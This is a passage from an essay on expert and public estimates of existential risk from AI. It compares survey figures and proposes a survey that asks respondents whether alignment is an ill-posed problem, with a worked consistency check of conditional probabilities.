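Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Researchers with experience at the leading AI companies disagree too. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Both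 spoke in an interview series whose makers found people mainly through their own contacts and admit that the sample isn't representative.

Survey results can depend as much on who answers as on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which adapted AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend an event about existential risk are probably more worried than most, though the Harvard survey also used a slightly different question and took place more than two years later.

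Two identical figures can also refer to very different events. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years without more safeguards. But the study defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith's power-seeking premise alone requires ten times as much financial damage, so this 10% can't be compared with AI Impacts' median.

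The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament in which few forecasters changed their minds, also asks people to explain their predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a disagreement about how soon governments will restrict AI. Some forecasters expected early restrictions and took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected late restrictions because they thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

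Both groups agreed that Anthropic had withheld the model but disagreed about what usually follows such a decision, so more evidence that it had happened would not have brought their forecasts together. People who agree that alignment is ill-posed can likewise disagree about what this implies for catastrophe risk. They would do better to compare their beliefs about those implications than to keep discussing whether alignment is ill-posed.

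### A survey question about ill-posedness

None of Field's nine statements or AI Impacts' three questions about Russell's argument covers whether alignment is a well-posed problem. Field chose his statements from the main objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Ill-posedness isn't among them, so it may not have been a common reason for scepticism, at least when Vael Gates conducted those interviews in 2022.

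Difficulty is a poor substitute for ill-posedness, because a problem can be well-posed and extremely hard, like P versus NP. Still, existing data could show whether people who think alignment is harder also expect more danger. The anonymised responses to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) are public, and about 95% of respondents answered one of the three questions about extinction.

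A better survey would ask about each form of ill-posedness separately, using statements such as "The main arguments for an AI catastrophe use terms with no clear meaning" and "Nobody will be able to state the alignment task precisely before companies build superhuman AI". Respondents would estimate how likely each statement is to be true. They would also estimate the probability of catastrophe as things stand, if they learned that the statement was true, and if they learned that it was false.

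Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 10% and is 80% sure that nobody will state the task in time. They would lower their estimate to 6% if they learned that somebody will. To be consistent, they should raise it to 11% if they learned that nobody will:

80% × 11% + 20% × 6% = 10%

The same person might think there is a 50% chance that the arguments for catastrophe rely on unclear terms. They might lower their estimate to 8% if they learned that this was true, and raise it to 12% if they learned that it was false. This kind of ill-posedness would then lower their estimate by two points, while the other kind would raise it by one. Asking only whether alignment is "well-posed" would hide this difference.

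Asking people only for their beliefs and risk estimates, without the hypothetical questions, would have the same problem as Field's correlations. People who think alignment is vague may also think AI progress will be slow, and that alone could explain their low estimates.

The survey should also ask half the respondents for their risk estimates first and the other half for their views on ill-posedness first, since AI Impacts' results suggest that small changes in presentation matter. And it should let people reject a question. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, a set of online polls from June 2026, asked whether robust alignment requires work during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, and one reader replied that this was "the wrong question". If many respondents said the same about a statement on ill-posedness, the survey would need a more precise statement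 before the answers could be informative.
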